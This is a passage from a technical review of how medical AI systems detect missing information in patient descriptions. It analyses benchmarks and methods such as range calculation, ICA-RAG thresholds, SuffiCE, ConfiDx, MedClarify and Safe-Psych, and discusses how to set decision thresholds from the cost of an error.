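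Some medical software is designed to make the same assumption. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, notes that MedCalc-Bench, the standard test of models on medical calculations, counts an input as absent or normal if the note doesn't mention it. To measure the effect, he created 1,200 synthetic emergency patients for six scoring systems and calculators, including HEART. Each item had a 30% chance of being missing from the patient's note.

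His own method divides the work. A language model reads the note and marks each item as present, absent or unknown, with an exact quotation as evidence. Ordinary code rejects any quotation that isn't in the note and calculates the range of possible scores. If the range leaves the risk category open, the code asks a simulated clinician, but only about items that could change the category. He compared this with three alternatives:

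| Method | Correct category | Questions per patient | Risk category too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the range | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
| Ask about every missing item | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| Let Claude Opus 5.5 decide what to ask | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| Treat missing items as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |

The most important result is in the last row, where treating missing items as normal gave about one patient in twelve too low a risk category. That rate depends on the study design, because Vera Zúñiga selected patients so that the note didn't settle the risk category in half the cases. A hospital with fuller notes would have a lower rate, but the errors would still understate risk, because treating an unknown finding as normal can only make a patient look healthier.

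Overall accuracy can hide how often a method puts patients in too low a category. In a second test, the simulated clinician sometimes didn't know the answer or got it wrong. The range method's accuracy fell to 87.0%, mostly because it abstained when it couldn't get a decisive fact. Treating missing items as normal did slightly better, at 88.0%, because it involved few questions and so rarely needed an answer the clinician couldn't give. But it put 8.4% of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.3% for the range method.

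Claude Opus 5.5 matched the range method when the clinician answered perfectly, although 9.5% of its questions could not have changed the result. With the unreliable clinician, it was 83.5% accurate and answered too early in 2.7% of cases, which the range method never did. A strong model can therefore come close to the range method, but only the range method guarantees that the system won't decide while its own range is still open.

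In a sample of 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench, only 52% contained enough facts to settle the risk category. The share was 90% for PERC, a rule for excluding a blood clot in the lung, and 13% for HEART. PERC excludes a clot only if the patient meets every criterion, so a single failed criterion settles the result whatever else is missing. HEART has graded items and two cut-offs, so one missing fact often leaves the category unsettled.

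### Diagnoses without a scoring rule

The arithmetic is exact, but a model has to interpret the text to get the inputs. In the real case reports, the true result lay outside the calculated range for 5–7% of notes because the model had misread something, mainly in the HEART items. One of those items is the doctor's impression of how suspicious the history sounds, which is hard to extract from a note that doesn't state it.

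A scoring rule also applies only to the risk it was designed to estimate. HEART estimates the risk of a heart attack and related events. Even if the invented man's total were certain to be low, it would give no reassurance about his aorta, and his description would still not contain enough information to justify sending him home.

Even diagnoses with formal criteria have this problem. Under the two-of-three rule for pancreatitis, a patient with abdominal pain and a high enough enzyme level meets the criteria, whatever a scan shows. The man with Bouveret syndrome had both, so a program could correctly report that he met the criteria and still miss the gallstone blocking his stomach.

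Most diagnoses have no such criteria. Nobody has a finite list of the facts that could matter in diagnosing chest pain, or a fixed number of points for each. Yin argues that a check can be complete only for a question that someone can specify formally. For diagnosis in general, a check can compare a proposed disease with the evidence, but it can't prove that no other disease was overlooked.

If the definition were extended to call a diagnosis determinable only when no possible missing fact would change it, almost no diagnosis would qualify, because a surprising scan or biopsy can overturn nearly any of them. A usable definition has to ignore missing facts that are unlikely enough, so it needs estimates of how likely they are and how much harm a mistake would do. Those estimates bring back the uncertainty that the scoring rules had removed.

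## Can the diagnosing model tell that information is missing?

The diagnosing model might provide such estimates. Given the whole description, it might assign its answer a low probability, or respond with a request for more information, when a decisive fact is missing. That signal would take little effort to obtain and would not require a checklist.

### Why ICA-RAG does not rely on the model's confidence

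Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Some retrieval systems, such as DRAGIN, search for documents when the model generates tokens with low probability. Jia and colleagues decided against this because models can be highly confident even when they lack the relevant knowledge, and many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. A separate sentence classifier doesn't need the model's confidence or its token probabilities.

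Their results only weakly support the decision. On the main collection of Chinese records, DRAGIN's F1 score was about two points below the same model's score without retrieval. But DRAGIN also differs from ICA-RAG in what it retrieves, and on a second collection it did slightly better than no retrieval (39.2% versus 38.5%).

### An early version for online consultations

Confidence-based checks are older than today's chatbots. Li, Peng and Wang (2022), in *Improving patient self-description in Chinese online consultation using contextual prompts*, studied a website where patients' opening messages averaged only 21 to 34 words, depending on the medical department. They trained a classifier to give each disease a probability, and measured its uncertainty with Shannon entropy:

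H = −Σ yⱼ log yⱼ,

where yⱼ is the probability of disease j. With logarithms to base 2, a classifier that is evenly split between aortic dissection and heart attack has an entropy of 1, and one that gives them 97% and 3% has an entropy of 0.19. If the entropy was above the average for the training patients, the system suggested topics for the patient to add.

In the experiment, the researchers added the suggested words to each message without asking patients whether they applied. Adding words chosen to lower the entropy most made the classifier slightly less accurate than adding none. For example, one message described a child with a sudden fever and an inflamed throat but no cold symptoms. The entropy-lowering words were "cough", "runny nose" and "virus", and the classifier diagnosed a cough, while the doctor had recorded a fever. Words chosen because they raised the probability of the correct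 disease generally improved accuracy. Low entropy therefore means that a description points strongly to one disease, which may be the wrong one.

### Training confidence to follow the evidence

Li, Shung and Stadie, who also built SIFT, address this with SuffiCE, published in October 2026 in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. SuffiCE trains a model's confidence on how often its diagnoses are correct. They divided clinical cases into history, examination, imaging and other tests, then made several versions of each case. Every version included the history and a different selection of the rest. A model diagnosed each version ten times, and the share of correct answers became the target confidence for that version.

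They then gave a copy of the model the same versions and asked it to choose between two letters without diagnosing: A to answer now, or S to seek more information. Its confidence is

c = exp(ℓ_A) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_S)),

where ℓ_A and ℓ_S are the model's raw scores for the two letters. Training moved c towards the share of correct answers. For a new patient, the trained copy reads the description once and needs no correct diagnosis.

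Confidence is usually called calibrated if answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. But calibrated confidence can still fail to show that information is missing. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time without a biopsy result and 100% of the time with it. If it had 60% confidence in both situations, it would be perfectly calibrated across an equal number of each, but its confidence would be useless for deciding whether to get the biopsy. Li and colleagues therefore also want the confidence to change by as much as the success rate does when the evidence changes.

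SuffiCE was tested with four models on 200 emergency admissions, each with one of four abdominal diseases, and on 209 cases based on exam questions, with about 30% of each set held back for testing. For Kimi K2.6, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and success rate, fell from 0.219 to 0.105 on the emergency cases and from 0.223 to 0.141 on the exam cases. Rescaling the original confidence achieved much of this gain by itself, bringing the scores to 0.124 and 0.150. But rescaling can't change which descriptions get the highest confidence, whereas SuffiCE raised the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one from 69% to 84% on the emergency cases.

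The claim that models are overconfident holds for only some of the untrained models. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on every dataset, while Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B were underconfident on every dataset, so no single correction would suit them all.

### An X-ray that suggests and a biopsy that confirms

One exam case is a two-day-old boy who is vomiting bile, has a swollen abdomen and has not passed his first stool. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks the nerve cells that it needs to move its contents along. An X-ray shows a blockage low in the bowel, which fits Hirschsprung disease but also has other causes. A biopsy finds no nerve cells, which confirms the diagnosis. The results for Qwen3.5-9B were:

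| Evidence shown | Correct answers out of 10 | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 4 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Everything | 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Before training, the model was almost certain of its diagnosis with the history alone. After training, its confidence stayed near one half until it received the biopsy result. That confidence was still much too high when the model had only the history, and it fell slightly when the examination was added, even though the number of correct answers doubled.

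The version of this case with the biopsy is also longer than the one with only the history and X-ray, so the case doesn't separate the effect of decisive evidence from the effect of more evidence. Li and colleagues separated the two using general-knowledge questions that each required three Wikipedia paragraphs. They replaced any missing paragraph with an irrelevant one, so the model always saw three. On questions that had to be solved in sequence, the model was right 6% of the time when only the last necessary paragraph was missing. Its average confidence in those cases was 0.71 before training and 0.16 after.

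The results were weaker on clinical cases. When Li and colleagues added evidence to a case, the correlation between the change in confidence and the change in success was 0.39 to 0.63 for the trained models, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 on the Wikipedia questions.

SuffiCE also offers a method that works without token probabilities. When the researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict Kimi K2.6's success, its Brier score was at least as good as that of Kimi trained to predict its own. A hospital could therefore train an open model to predict when a closed one will be right, using only the closed model's graded answers. The smallest Qwen model was much worse at predicting Kimi's success.

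Changing the type of case caused more problems. After training on exam cases, Qwen3.5-9B ranked emergency cases better than the untrained model, but its Brier score was worse (0.167 compared with 0.124) because it had become too cautious. Any threshold would have to be set again for the new type of case.

SuffiCE also defines sufficiency as the model's success rate at naming the disease, which is narrower than whether the description supports a decision such as surgery. In the emergency test, the model had to choose among four diseases, so its confidence couldn't reflect the chance that the patient had a different one.

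### How predictable is the diagnosis?

Another signal is how easily a model could have predicted the name of a diagnosis from the description. For a diagnosis d made of N tokens x₁ to x_N, and a case text c, the conditional perplexity is

PPL(d | c) = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | c, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)).

If the two tokens in a diagnosis's name have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the name's perplexity is 1/√(0.1 × 0.4) = 5, the same as if each token were one of five equally likely options. Lower perplexity means the name is more predictable.

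*Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, September 2026) used lists of ten possible diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced in 2023 for 392 published cases. A small separate model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored the perplexity of every diagnosis. Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43.3, and wrong ones had a median of 133.3. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen wrong one about 67% of the time (an AUC of 0.666).

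That was too weak to pick out the correct diagnosis in a list. The correct diagnosis scored better than the average wrong one in 88–91% of the lists that contained it, but better than the strongest wrong one in only about a quarter. GPT-4's own order put a correct diagnosis first in 214 of the 340 lists that contained one, while sorting by perplexity would have done so in 82.

Perplexity also depends on wording. A common name is easier to predict than a rare one, and the later tokens of a long name may be obvious once the model has the first few. A formula using only such features, including the name's length and the words it shared with the case, had an AUC of 0.639. Perplexity alone had 0.671 in the same analysis, and combining the two gave 0.694, so perplexity adds a little information beyond these features. The scoring model may also have seen some of the published cases in training.

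More importantly for a completeness check, the researchers didn't remove any facts. Their results show how well perplexity separates right from wrong diagnoses when the case report is complete, but not whether it rises when the decisive finding is missing. Deleting that finding and scoring the same diagnosis again would test this while keeping the wording of the diagnosis constant.

### Learning the criteria for a diagnosis

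In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected professional diagnostic criteria for 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system and identified the evidence for those criteria in hospital notes. They then masked part of the evidence in half of the notes, while experts checked that the likely diagnosis stayed the same. They trained four open models with 70 billion parameters on 17,057 of these notes to name the disease, explain the choice and report whether the evidence met the criteria. The trained models are called ConfiDx.

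In one example, the note suggested acute liver failure but didn't rule out a history of cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). ConfiDx gave the right diagnosis and warned that the patient might instead have cirrhosis that had suddenly worsened, a kind of warning ICA-RAG can't give.

The reported accuracy at recognising uncertainty was at most 5.7% before training and 59–66% after it. Since half the notes were incomplete, guessing would be right half the time, so "accuracy" here probably means the share of incomplete notes that the model flagged. If so, the published F1 scores also imply how many complete notes it flagged by mistake:

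| Model and test notes | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| Best untrained model, familiar diseases | 6% | 6% |
| Best ConfiDx model, familiar diseases | 66% | 20% |
| Average ConfiDx model, another hospital | 50% | 25% |
| Average ConfiDx model, unfamiliar diseases | 47% | 42% |

On this reading, the untrained models could not recognise incomplete notes, and ConfiDx learned to do so for the diseases it was trained on. For new diseases, it mostly learned to flag more notes as incomplete. Zhou and colleagues call its performance on these diseases fairly robust, which seems too generous.

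In a smaller test, older commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, were given the correct diagnosis and its criteria and asked whether each of 20 published case reports contained enough evidence. They were right on 9 to 13 reports, while the ConfiDx models were right on 16 to 18. The commercial models did poorly even when given the criteria, although 20 reports are too few for a precise comparison.

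Medical experts did better than ConfiDx on every task in a test of 200 notes. One group's recognition of uncertainty improved by 10.7% when they also saw ConfiDx's output.

### Stating that a value is missing

A simpler remedy would be to state in the description what is missing, for example "left-arm blood pressure: not measured". *Mind the data gap* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) tested this with ten models and up to 5,000 hospital patients per task. From each patient's age and laboratory results, the models estimated the chance of a long stay, death in hospital or readmission. The prompt either left out tests that nobody had done or listed them as not measured, with or without an instruction to consider why they were missing.

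The effects were inconsistent. For GPT-OSS 20B, all three ways of drawing attention to the gaps improved predictions of long stays but worsened predictions of death. For Qwen3 14B, the instruction to consider missing tests raised calibration error by more than 50%. Larger models tended to benefit more, but not to a statistically significant degree. The study concerns prognosis, so the effects might differ for diagnosis.

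A missing test can be informative because doctors choose which tests to order. In one response, GPT-OSS 20B reasoned that nobody had measured lactate because the doctors did not suspect severe sepsis or shock. That is plausible for a hospital record, but when a patient copies out a blood test at home, the lactate may be missing because the patient didn't type it. For the invented man, "not measured" could lead a model to the falsely reassuring conclusion that a doctor saw no reason to compare his arms. ClinDet-Bench found a similar error, in which models treated unmentioned findings as absent.

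### Asking a second model what is missing

A system could also have a second model review the description. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of review on notes that summarise medical consultations. The reviewing models, or judges, had both the transcript and the note. In 293 pairs of notes, one note was correct and the other lacked the main statement of one fact. In another 202 pairs, the flawed note contained an added or altered fact.

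Eight versions of the judge gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of the pairs with an added or altered fact (counting ties as half), but in only 50–63% of the pairs with an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Asking explicitly about missing information mainly produced more warnings. One yes/no judge then flagged 40.3% of the notes with omissions, up from 9.6%, but it also flagged 31.8% of the correct notes, up from 8.9%.

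Fox and colleagues attribute this to the judge having no text to check. They did better by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This caught 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of correct notes. A single prompt describing the same procedure caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both methods still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

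The judges in the main experiment ran without step-by-step reasoning, and a second model family did somewhat better. But the judges also had a transcript that contained the missing fact, an advantage that a check on a patient description lacks. If nobody asked about or measured a fact, the list would have to come from medical knowledge, as in the checklists described earlier.

### Where confidence and sentence labels fail together

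The diagnosing model's confidence can add to ICA-RAG's labels because that model processes the sentences together. If the invented man's two arm readings are in separate sentences, the diagnosing model can compare them, but the classifier can't. Deleting unimportant sentences from his description inflates the completeness score, but should hardly change a confidence that tracks the model's success. Unlike a single probability, the labels show which sentences seem to matter.

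Disagreement between the score and the model's confidence could therefore be useful. If the score is high but confidence is low, strong clues might point to different diseases. A low score with high confidence might mean that a long description contains the decisive facts among many trivial ones. This is only a suggestion, because none of these studies tested its signal alongside sentence labels.

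Agreement between the two signals is less reassuring. Suppose the invented man describes his pain as pressure instead of tearing, mentions that he smokes and has high blood pressure, and nobody compares his arms. Most of the sentences could be labelled A or B, and the model could confidently diagnose a heart attack. If most patients with such a description did have a heart attack, even well-calibrated confidence would be high. The diagnosis would still be wrong for this man, and neither signal would reveal the error, because nothing in the text shows that the arm comparison is missing. If the same model also produced the masking labels, gaps in its medical knowledge would affect both signals.

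## When should a system proceed, retrieve, ask or warn?

A completeness score becomes a safety check only when it changes what the system does next. ICA-RAG uses two thresholds for this. In the version of the paper dated 23 May 2025, Jia and colleagues set the proceed threshold at 0.3 and the warning threshold at 0.1, with these results:

- Above 0.3, the model diagnoses directly from the description.
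- Between 0.3 and 0.1, the system retrieves medical documents and the model diagnoses with their help.
- Below 0.1, the system also retrieves and diagnoses, but warns that critical information is sparse and the diagnosis may be wrong.

The paper lists the two values among its settings and doesn't explain how anyone chose them.

### What the thresholds let through

A description can pass the 0.3 threshold quite easily. If it contains only critical and unimportant sentences, it passes if more than two in nine are critical. It can also pass with no critical sentences if more than half of its sentences are useful. A description with only useful sentences scores 0.5, so the model diagnoses from it without help.

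Under this rule, the system can diagnose directly from a record that the labelling model misdiagnosed. When the model gets a full record wrong, every sentence in it gets a B or a C. If more than half get a B, the record scores above 0.3, which is high enough for direct diagnosis. For new patients, a classifier assigns the labels, but it learned from records labelled this way and also tends to mislabel Bs as As.

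The warning has the opposite problem. It can never appear, because no description can score below 0.1. If the invented man's description said only that he lives with his wife, it would score exactly 0.1. The system would try to retrieve documents without warning anyone, but it would have nothing to search for, because ICA-RAG searches only with A and B sentences. If the description also mentioned his chest pain and lack of allergies, it would score 0.23. The system could then search for chest pain, but it still wouldn't give a warning.

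The paper's three example records don't follow the published thresholds either:

| Score | Action under the published thresholds | Action in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | Diagnose directly | Diagnosed directly |
| 0.47 | Diagnose directly | Retrieved |
| 0.27 | Retrieve, no warning | Warned |

A proceed threshold between 0.47 and 0.63 and a warning threshold between 0.27 and 0.47 would explain all three. Jia and colleagues may have run the examples with different settings from the ones they list. If so, a reader can't tell which settings produced the main results, and a hospital that used the published values would get a system that never warns and retrieves less often than the examples suggest.

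### Does choosing when to retrieve improve diagnoses?

When ICA-RAG retrieves, it searches its disease library separately with each A and B sentence. Each search returns up to 100 passages of about 200 words. The program counts how many passages came from each document and keeps the five with the most. The language model then compares these documents with the patient's findings, discards any that conflict, and diagnoses from the rest.

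Jia and colleagues tested the system on three collections of Chinese records: CMEMR, the main collection from a medical website; ClinicalBench, from hospitals; and CMB-Clin, mostly from textbooks. The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | CMEMR (about 9,900 records) | ClinicalBench (1,500) | CMB-Clin (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no retrieval | 48.82 | 38.46 | 52.14 |
| Prompt about atypical features, no retrieval | 48.68 | 37.87 | 54.83 |
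| LongRAG, which always retrieves | 49.07 | 39.25 | 51.81 |
| Adaptive-RAG, which classifies the whole text | 49.27 | 38.04 | 53.44 |
| ICA-RAG | 50.88 | 40.79 | 53.53 |

ICA-RAG did best on the two larger collections. On the textbook cases, a prompt that highlighted atypical features scored 1.3 points higher without retrieving anything, but 74 cases are too few to conclude much from that difference.

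On CMEMR, recall (the share of true diseases that the model named) rose from 49.1% with step-by-step reasoning to 53.4%, while precision (the share of named diseases that were true) stayed at 48.6%. For safety, a gain in recall is better than a gain in precision, since an extra disease on a list usually does less harm than a missing one.

Jia and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Removing the decision module, which also filters the searches, lowered the score on CMEMR by 2.8 points and left F1 at 48.07%. Removing any of the other three parts (the splitting of documents into passages, the ranking by passage count, or the discarding of conflicting documents) lowered it by 1.0 to 1.3 points.

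Retrieval often worsened the other systems' performance. The paper compares five of them with step-by-step reasoning on three collections, and retrieval gave the lower F1 in 10 of the 15 comparisons. The largest loss was 8.6 points, on the textbook cases. A small model may follow a retrieved document about the wrong disease. All the systems used the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same library, so a stronger model might lose less.

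A stronger model might also matter more than the decision whether to retrieve. When Jia and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model in ICA-RAG with a 14-billion-parameter one, F1 rose by 3.1 points. The full system beat the smaller model without retrieval by 2.1 points.

These results don't show whether the thresholds work as a safety check. F1 measures the quality of the final diagnoses over all records. Evaluating a safety check also requires the error rate among the records that scored above 0.3, but the paper doesn't report that rate or how many records took each route. Its only example of the warning is the record that scored 0.27, and one record isn't enough to calculate how many insufficient descriptions the warning would miss or how many sufficient ones it would flag.

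### Setting a threshold from the cost of a mistake

One way to justify a threshold is to compare the harm from a wrong diagnosis with the cost of pausing to check. Let p be the chance that a direct diagnosis is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of pausing. Suppose for the moment that pausing would always prevent the error. Diagnosing directly then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, while pausing costs c. The system should proceed only if (1 − p)L is no more than c, which means

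p ≥ 1 − c/L.

If a wrong diagnosis does 100 units of harm and pausing does 2, the model must have at least a 98% chance of being right to proceed. If a wrong diagnosis does only 10 units of harm, 80% is enough. The formula uses only the ratio of the two harms, so the choice of unit doesn't matter.

The harms of a wrong answer depend on the decision it informs, even when the disease is the same. The same p could justify sending the hypothetical man for a scan without coming close to justifying sending him home, so a single threshold can't be right for every use of the answer.

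A system can't simply replace ICA-RAG's threshold of 0.3 with 0.98, because nothing in the formula for the completeness score makes 0.98 correspond to a 98% chance of being right. The relationship between the score and the chance of being right may also differ between specialties. ICA-RAG did worse in dermatology, oncology, and obstetrics and gynaecology than in other departments, and Jia and colleagues suggest that oncology depends heavily on scans. A cancer record and a chest infection record with the same score could therefore carry very different risks.

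### Turning a score into a chance of being right

A hospital can find out what a score means by testing it on held-out cases, which are records with known diagnoses that played no part in building the system. It scores each record, has the model diagnose it directly, and counts the errors at each level of the score. Suppose that 1,000 held-out records gave the following invented results, with a cost of 2 for each pause and the assumption that a pause prevents the error:

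| Lowest score for a direct diagnosis | Direct diagnoses | Errors among them | Total cost if an error costs 100 | Total cost if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 200 | 2 | 1,800 | 1,620 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 15 | 2,500 | 1,150 |
| 0.3 | 800 | 64 | 6,800 | 1,040 |
| No minimum | 1,000 | 150 | 15,000 | 1,500 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.7 when the penalty for an error is 100, and 0.3 when it is 10. ICA-RAG's published value could therefore be sensible for minor decisions but dangerous for serious ones, even if the score works well.

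In this example, the error rate is 1% when the system diagnoses a fifth of the records directly, 3% at half, 8% at four fifths and 15% when it diagnoses all of them. Plotting these figures gives a risk–coverage curve. If the score contained no information about errors, the curve would be flat at 15%, and raising the threshold would only make the system pause more often. A curve like this would be the most useful addition to the ICA-RAG paper.

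An average can make a threshold look safer than it is. With a minimum score of 0.5, 97% of the direct diagnoses are right, which seems close to the required 98%, but the 200 records scoring above 0.7 raise that average. Among the 300 records scoring between 0.5 and 0.7, 13 diagnoses (4.3%) are wrong. The formula applies to each patient, so the system should have paused on those 300.

A small sample can also make a system look safer than it is. A system that made no errors in 300 held-out cases could still have a true error rate close to 1%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. In the invented table, two errors in 200 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 3%, so the hospital would need more cases before it could claim to have met the 2% limit.

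Trying many thresholds on the same cases makes this worse, since one of them may look good by luck. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold with a guarantee that allows for the choice. It counts a loss whenever the system diagnoses directly and is wrong, so raising the threshold can never increase the number of losses. For n held-out cases and a tolerated rate α, it picks the lowest threshold for which

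(number of losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next patient as a wrong direct diagnosis, which is the worst case. If that patient comes from the same population as the held-out cases, the chance of a wrong direct diagnosis is at most α, averaged over repeated uses of the procedure.

With the invented records and a tolerated rate of 2%, a minimum score of 0.5 passes (16/1,001, or 1.6%) and 0.3 fails (65/1,001, or 6.5%). But the 2% limit applies to all patients, including those for whom the system paused. At a minimum score of 0.5, 3% of the patients who got a direct diagnosis got a wrong one. The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate for any particular disease. If five of the 1,000 patients had an aortic dissection, the system could misdiagnose all five and still pass.

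The guarantee also lapses when the type of patient or the diagnosing model changes, and the hospital must then calibrate again.

Many medical systems use thresholds without this work. *MedClarify*, built by Wong and colleagues, questions a simulated patient until its confidence in the leading diagnosis exceeds 0.97, that diagnosis leads the next by more than 0.85, or it has asked ten questions. Wong and colleagues measured its calibration by grouping diagnoses by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with the share that were right. The average gap was 0.16, compared with 0.37 for a simpler questioning system. This is a large improvement, but the gap is still too wide for a confidence of 0.97 to be taken to mean that 97% of the diagnoses are right.

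### Retrieving and asking fix different errors

So far, pausing has always prevented the error. In practice, an action corrects a wrong diagnosis with some probability q and spoils a right one with some probability r. The expected benefit of the action is

(1 − p)·q·L − p·r·L − c.

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of diagnosing the invented man correctly and an error costs 100. Retrieval costs 0.1 and has a 2% chance of spoiling a right answer, while measuring the blood pressure in both arms costs 2 and spoils nothing. How much each action helps depends on the cause of the possible error. In the table, the more suitable action for each situation has a decent chance of correcting the error (80% for measuring and 50% for retrieving), and the other has a chance of 5%:

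| Situation | Benefit of retrieving | Benefit of measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has compared his arms | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| Both readings are in the description, but the model doesn't know what they mean | 13.5 | −0.5 |

These numbers are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. The model is equally likely to be right in both situations, so the system can't choose between the two actions by applying a threshold to that probability. The system also has to determine whether the problem is a missing fact or missing medical knowledge.

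ICA-RAG retrieves when the score is low, which suits the second situation. But a low completeness score is supposed to indicate the first situation, where retrieval helps least.

The formula does support ICA-RAG's choice to skip retrieval for easy cases, provided that the score identifies those cases correctly. If retrieval corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, it helps only when the model has less than a two-thirds chance of being right without it, even if retrieval adds no delay or expense.

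### How much can questions recover?

Wong and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when facts are missing and how much it gains by asking for them. They hid one category of information at a time in 469 written cases from three collections. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without scans, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination.

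These averages are a poor guide to what one patient's description needs. The decisive sign for the invented man is the difference between his arms, which is a physical examination finding. A system that first asked for the most valuable category on average would ask for his blood tests instead.

MedClarify chooses its questions case by case. The model first lists five possible diagnoses with a confidence for each. It then writes questions meant to weaken the leading diagnosis and support one of the others, plus one question that looks for diseases outside the list. For each question, the model diagnoses the patient twice, once as if the answer were yes and once as if it were no. The information gain is

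IG = H(now) − ½[H(if yes) + H(if no)],

where H is the Shannon entropy of the confidences. The final score for a question is 0.5 times this gain, plus 0.35 times a measure of how unrelated the diseases under the two answers are, plus 0.15 times a measure that favours keeping several diagnoses open. MedClarify asks the question with the highest score and updates its confidences with Bayes' rule.

The ½ in the formula treats yes and no as equally likely, which can overstate the information a question is expected to provide. Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability each to aortic dissection and heart attack, so the entropy is 1 bit. One possible question is whether the blood pressure differs between the arms. A yes would raise the probability of dissection to 97%, and a no would lower it to 40%. The formula gives a gain of 0.42 bits. But those percentages are consistent with the initial 50%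 only if the chance of a yes is about 18%, which makes the true expected gain 0.17 bits.

Even a corrected information gain would not account for the harm at stake. A question that separates two forms of pneumonia can reduce entropy as much as one that reveals a dissection. MedClarify's measure of how unrelated diagnoses are helps somewhat, but it compares them by chapter of the International Classification of Diseases, so it does not separate dissection from heart attack, which are both in the chapter on circulatory diseases.

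In the hardest test, the model was given only the patient's basic details and main symptom. Averaged over the three collections, it was right about 17% of the time when it diagnosed at once, 38% when it asked questions without MedClarify's selection method, and 44% with MedClarify. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking any questions at all. Compared with diagnosing at once, MedClarify cut errors by about a third, but more than half of the diagnoses were still wrong. The 48% in the paper's introduction doesn't fit these averages.

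The choice of question mattered more when the model lacked only one category of information. When the scans were hidden in cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, ordinary questions raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, while MedClarify raised it by 23.7. When the laboratory results were hidden, the gains were 1.7 and 11.5 points. A model missing one kind of fact needs to find that fact, and general questions rarely uncover it.

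The patient in one published example is a 50-year-old man with acute pancreatitis who has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. The ordinary questions covered the heart, lungs and aorta, and the model diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify's questions included ones about nausea, vomiting and alcohol, and the model correctly diagnosed pancreatitis.

These gains would probably be smaller in a real clinic. The simulated patient had the full case, including the hidden results, and answered clearly whenever the case contained the answer, so it could report what a scan showed. A real patient who hasn't had a scan can't do that, so someone would have to order one and wait for the result. The 23.7 points are better read as the value of getting the missing scan result than as the value of talking to the patient.

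The same limit applies to simpler facts. Both interviews in the pancreatitis example included a question about whether the man's pulse or blood pressure differed between his arms, which few people at home could answer reliably. A system needs to account for who can supply a missing fact, because the cost c is very different for the patient, a nurse with a blood pressure cuff and a radiology department.

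The advantage of choosing questions carefully may also shrink as models improve. On MediQ, one of the three collections, MedClarify's lead over ordinary questions was 7.8 points with DeepSeek-R1 and 4.9 with Llama, but only 2.3 with GPT-5.1, or about three patients out of 129.

### Do models stop when a description is insufficient?

MedClarify asks a question unless one of its stopping rules applies. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise for themselves when to ask. Its dataset, Safe-Psych, has 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Each note has up to five sections, in the order a hospital would usually gather them: presenting symptoms, psychiatric history, psychiatric examination, psychological tests, and other relevant illnesses.

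Two psychiatrists read each anonymised note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis. If it did, they marked the section where the evidence first became sufficient, and if it didn't, they recorded what was missing. The researchers ignored the hospital's original diagnosis, because the doctors who made it had met the patient and may have known things the note left out. The labels therefore describe whether the text itself was sufficient, which is what a completeness score should track.

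The psychiatrists agreed on whether a note was sufficient 90.4% of the time, but mostly on the easy notes. Both called 81% of the notes sufficient and 9% insufficient, and they disagreed on the remaining 10%. When at least one called a note insufficient, the other agreed less than half the time. A senior psychiatrist settled the disagreements, but any system that tries to match these labels is aiming at a standard that experts find hard to apply.

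In one test, nine models and model variants received the full notes and were told to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient. Most still gave a diagnosis for more than 60% of the insufficient notes, and Gemma-3-27B did so for over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B made this error less often but declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the sufficient notes. In general, models that made fewer unsafe diagnoses also withheld more diagnoses that the evidence supported.

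In another test, the models saw one section of a case at a time. A model that asked for concrete information saw the next section, and a diagnosis ended the case. The prompt didn't mention asking or declining. After the first section, Mistral and Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more in over half of the cases that required it. GPT-5.4 did so in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than a tenth. The models made most of their diagnoses before seeing the section that the psychiatrists considered sufficient.

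Mistral's high rate of asking is less impressive given its other result. A model that tends not to diagnose will ask for more information when the evidence is thin, but it will also fail to diagnose when the evidence is good. Such a model would look safe if it were tested only on insufficient descriptions.

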